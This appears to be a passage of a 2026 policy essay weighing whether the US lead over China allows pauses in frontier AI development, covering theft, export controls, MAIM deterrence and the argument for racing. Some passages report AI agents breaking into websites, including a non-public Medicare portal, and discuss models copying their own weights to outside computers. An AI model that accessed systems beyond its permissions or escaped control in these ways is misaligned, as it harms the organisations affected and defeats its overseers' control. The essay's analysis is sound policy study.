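Published Chinese models are roughly two to eight months behind, so the United States could wait between zero and four times, for the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, without losing its lead. That may not be enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of that length would take 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two Amodei wanted but longer than the lead. Six waits of 14 days would take 84 days. Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he should stop.

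The table probably overstates the cost of waiting, because researchers can go on working with the older model. If the new model would make research g times as fast, a wait of W days sets a company back by

W × (1 − 1/g)

days. A 90-day wait costs 45 days if the new model doubles the speed of research, and 81 days if it multiplies the speed by ten. Waiting is therefore cheap while self-improvement is weak and expensive once it is strong, which is when Amodei most wants companies to wait.

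Whether waiting shrinks the lead also depends on how rivals copy. If Chinese developers could advance only by imitating released American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the lead would stay the same however often the leader waited. Theft is much worse for the leader, because someone who stole a new model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) at the start of a 90-day wait could use the model for research at once, while the company that built it held back. Without good security, the leader could lose its lead to the thief by waiting.

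Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that theft or copying would make the American lead "functionally illusory", but still thinks the United States could slow down without falling behind. He gives more weight to the country's computing capacity, which he estimates at nine times China's. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing capacity of a Chinese counterpart. He thinks this might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good, because extra chips speed up research less than proportionally. If so, the American laboratory could work at 53 per cent of its full speed and still match its rival.

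If American research were already 1.9 times as fast, the lead should have been growing by almost 11 months a year, but it has not. Copying may explain the difference, or the estimate may be too high for current conditions. Parrack expects computing capacity to matter more as AI does more of the research. This is plausible, but it makes his argument partly a forecast.

A lead improves safety only if the leader uses some of it to slow down. Anthropic used its six-week delay to move staff to security work, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release after its agents' break-ins. So companies will give up some time, at least after a scare. But they face pressure from investors as well as from China, and each one's closest competitor is usually another American company. If OpenAI is two weeks behind Anthropic, an eight-month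 lead over DeepSeek gives Anthropic little room to slow down. This is why Amodei wants common limits, though he notes that some agreements between competitors are legally difficult without government support.

The government has offered little support. The president dismissed the September proposal within days as a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). By early December, VandeHei and Allen had found no new laws and no real enforcement.

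### Leading in what, and for whose benefit?

Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead in AI. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has better robots, more factories using AI or stronger cyber defences. He would count a lead only if it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by letting it attack power stations without being detected or cause damage the victim cannot repair. How long a country can wait depends on how its lead is measured. A 90-day wait would use up the two-month lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro on its developer's benchmarks, but less than half of the lead in the simulated network attack.

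Bauschard also accuses Amodei of fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey Beijing. This is only partly fair, because in the passage he quotes, Amodei first warns that Chinese projects will risk misalignment, and discusses the possibility of military domination only for the case where they avoid it.

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit its biggest companies. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but businesses building small custom models can't. That worry is reasonable for audits and risk assessments if a law covers everyone, but it is a poor objection to a waiting period for models that advance the frontier, since a start-up without such a model wouldn't have to wait. VandeHei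 and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that users can download and alter.

But making everyone wait equally long would also tend to preserve the existing order, which benefits whoever is first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. In November, Amodei answered by asking for a law. Whether the rules favour Anthropic would then depend on Congress and whoever enforces them.

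### Do export controls lengthen the lead?

If a lead gives the United States time to work on safety, denying chips to China could give it more. The best evidence is the American advantage in computing capacity. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He had little reason to flatter the American policy, though complaining about the ban might have helped get it relaxed.

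However, after four years of export controls, Chinese models are still only months behind American ones, partly because Chinese developers have found ways around the controls.

That doesn't show that the controls failed, because nobody knows how close Chinese models would be with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. They might have taken the lead. The US government has also changed the rules repeatedly and approved large sales. The controls have clearly widened the gap in chips. They have probably widened the gap in models too, though perhaps only slightly, and the effect may not be visible until developers have trained a new generation of models under the stricter rules of November 2026.

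A longer lead also has a drawback if it makes China less willing to coordinate. In a September essay, Amodei asked for a slowdown and urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry called his warning "fearmongering", according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), and state media described the plan as an American attempt at containment. Chinese officials might have objected to any American proposal, but Amodei was asking them to trust a company that wanted to keep China behind.

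Chinese opinion extends beyond the official reaction. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026) finds that Chinese technology and policy circles, much like Americans, were sceptical of the calls for a slowdown but didn't reject them. Export controls didn't prevent all cooperation either. During Xi Jinping's state visit that September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline doesn't slow either side's AI development, so it is weak evidence about whether China would join a slowdown while the controls last.

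### Locks, tests and secrets

Treating AI as a matter of national security can also bring in people who know how to protect dangerous technology and information. Spy agencies understand how foreign spies steal secrets, and weapons laboratories know which details of a nuclear or biological weapon a model must not reveal. AI companies need this help. Miles Brundage, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, judged in 2025 that they were far from ready to stop capable state attackers, and Parrack thinks they are still not on track to be ready.

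Good security may also help against loss of control. A system that stops a spy from copying a model's weights also makes it harder for the model to copy itself to an outside computer. Limits on network access and records of who used which chips would help catch both kinds of copying. This is probably the strongest reason to think race framing has improved safety, because the same spending protects against both theft and loss of control.

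Still, a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses needs locks and guards even if no rival country wants the viruses, and treating AI as a hazard could justify protecting models in the same way. Security officials who focus on foreign rivals may also overlook threats from the AI systems themselves. Parrack lists websites that OpenAI's agents entered in 2026, including a non-public Australian Medicare portal, and reports that the company notified more than 100 organisations of their misbehaviour. Defences built only to keep foreigners out would not have stopped these agents.

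If the government classifies its tests, a company may learn that its model is dangerous while outside researchers and competitors do not. The autonomy tests in the Biden administration's memorandum didn't last, and in October 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation, agreed to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices from outside. People skilled at keeping secrets are valuable, but they need instructions to look for accidents as well as theft.

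### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks proposed a different way to stop a reckless sprint. They expected states to sabotage any project that seemed about to give a rival lasting dominance, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A threatened state could start with spying and covert damage to a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. If every government knew this, none would gain by sprinting. Wang had said in January that America must win the AI war, but in March the paper warned that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would invite attack.

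Under this theory, rivalry lowers the risk because each side polices the other. This arrangement requires little trust and, unlike a treaty, doesn't need China to sign.

MAIM depends on seeing the danger in time. Jason Ross Arnold questions whether states can do that in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A satellite can find a large data centre but not the algorithm running inside it, so a state might miss a real breakthrough or attack an ordinary commercial project. Nuclear deterrence is simpler in this respect because governments mostly threaten to retaliate after an attack everyone can see. MAIM requires them to act before the harm, based on an estimate of what a rival's model will soon be able to do.

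Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways a country can prevent an attack on its AGI project: protect the project so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival by being open or sharing technology. Retaliation is hard to threaten credibly when nobody can tell who corrupted a training run. Protection undermines MAIM, because the threat of sabotage doesn't deter a country from building superintelligence in a data centre that saboteurs can't reach. A government therefore can't fully pursue both MAIM and the security measures that protect a lead.

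A threatened state might attack more than the AI project itself. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI. The prospect of sabotage may make leaders more careful, but it may also make them hide their projects or strike early. No country has publicly adopted the policy, so there is no record of which effect would be stronger.

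### Kreps's case for speed

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the same collection, defends racing itself. She starts from Jervis's security dilemma and the years between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects the period before AGI to resemble those years, except that progress in code and data is harder to see than missiles. Getting through that period quickly, she argues, would leave governments less time to misjudge each other.

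She also thinks AGI could help once it arrives. A leader considering a blockade could use it to simulate the economic damage and how the rival might interpret the move. Governments and companies could build their own simulators but agree on common ways to test them and present the results. Even with different goals, they might come to expect the same consequences from a given action.

Kreps assumes that governments can observe one another's test results and the scale of their training, and that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Her argument depends mostly on the first assumption. Openness reduces guessing at any speed, whereas a fast secret race would leave governments as ignorant as a slow one and give them less time to correct a mistake. She concedes that a country could put itself at a disadvantage if it alone disclosed its progress. Her Cold War example also supports openness more than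 speed, because spy satellites, a hotline and arms control, rather than faster bomb-building, made Washington and Moscow less likely to misread each other after 1962.

The second assumption matters because a race can save years only if AGI is years away. Brundage predicted in the same collection that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, there is no long period of uncertainty left to shorten. He also found that companies that once held models back for many months now often give outside testers only days or weeks. He attributed part of this change to better testing procedures and part to competition.

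### When competition and caution are compatible

Some precautions help the side that takes them compete, or at least don't slow it down. These include protecting model weights, reporting incidents to a rival and making models reliable enough to sell. Racing conflicts only with precautions that take time, such as waiting, testing for months or not building a model.

A leader that plans delays needs a lead longer than those delays in the abilities that matter for security. It also has to keep its models from being stolen, because a follower that steals them can skip the delay. The United States may have a long enough lead for a few short delays, but it probably does not protect its models well enough to prevent theft.

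The leader must also commit to using its lead for safety work before it knows how tempting it will be to keep that lead. Evaluators embedded in a company can check whether it keeps this commitment, and a law could hold its American competitors to the same one. Without such a law, the most careful company risks losing its place to the next American laboratory long before China catches up.

Finally, the rival must have a reason not to treat the lead as a threat to its survival. Limits that the rival can check on what the leader will do with its AI would help more than a bigger lead. If the necessary delays add up to more than the lead, as six delays of 60 days or more could, the leader will need the rival to slow down too. Export controls and promises of victory are then useful only if they help bring China to an agreement.
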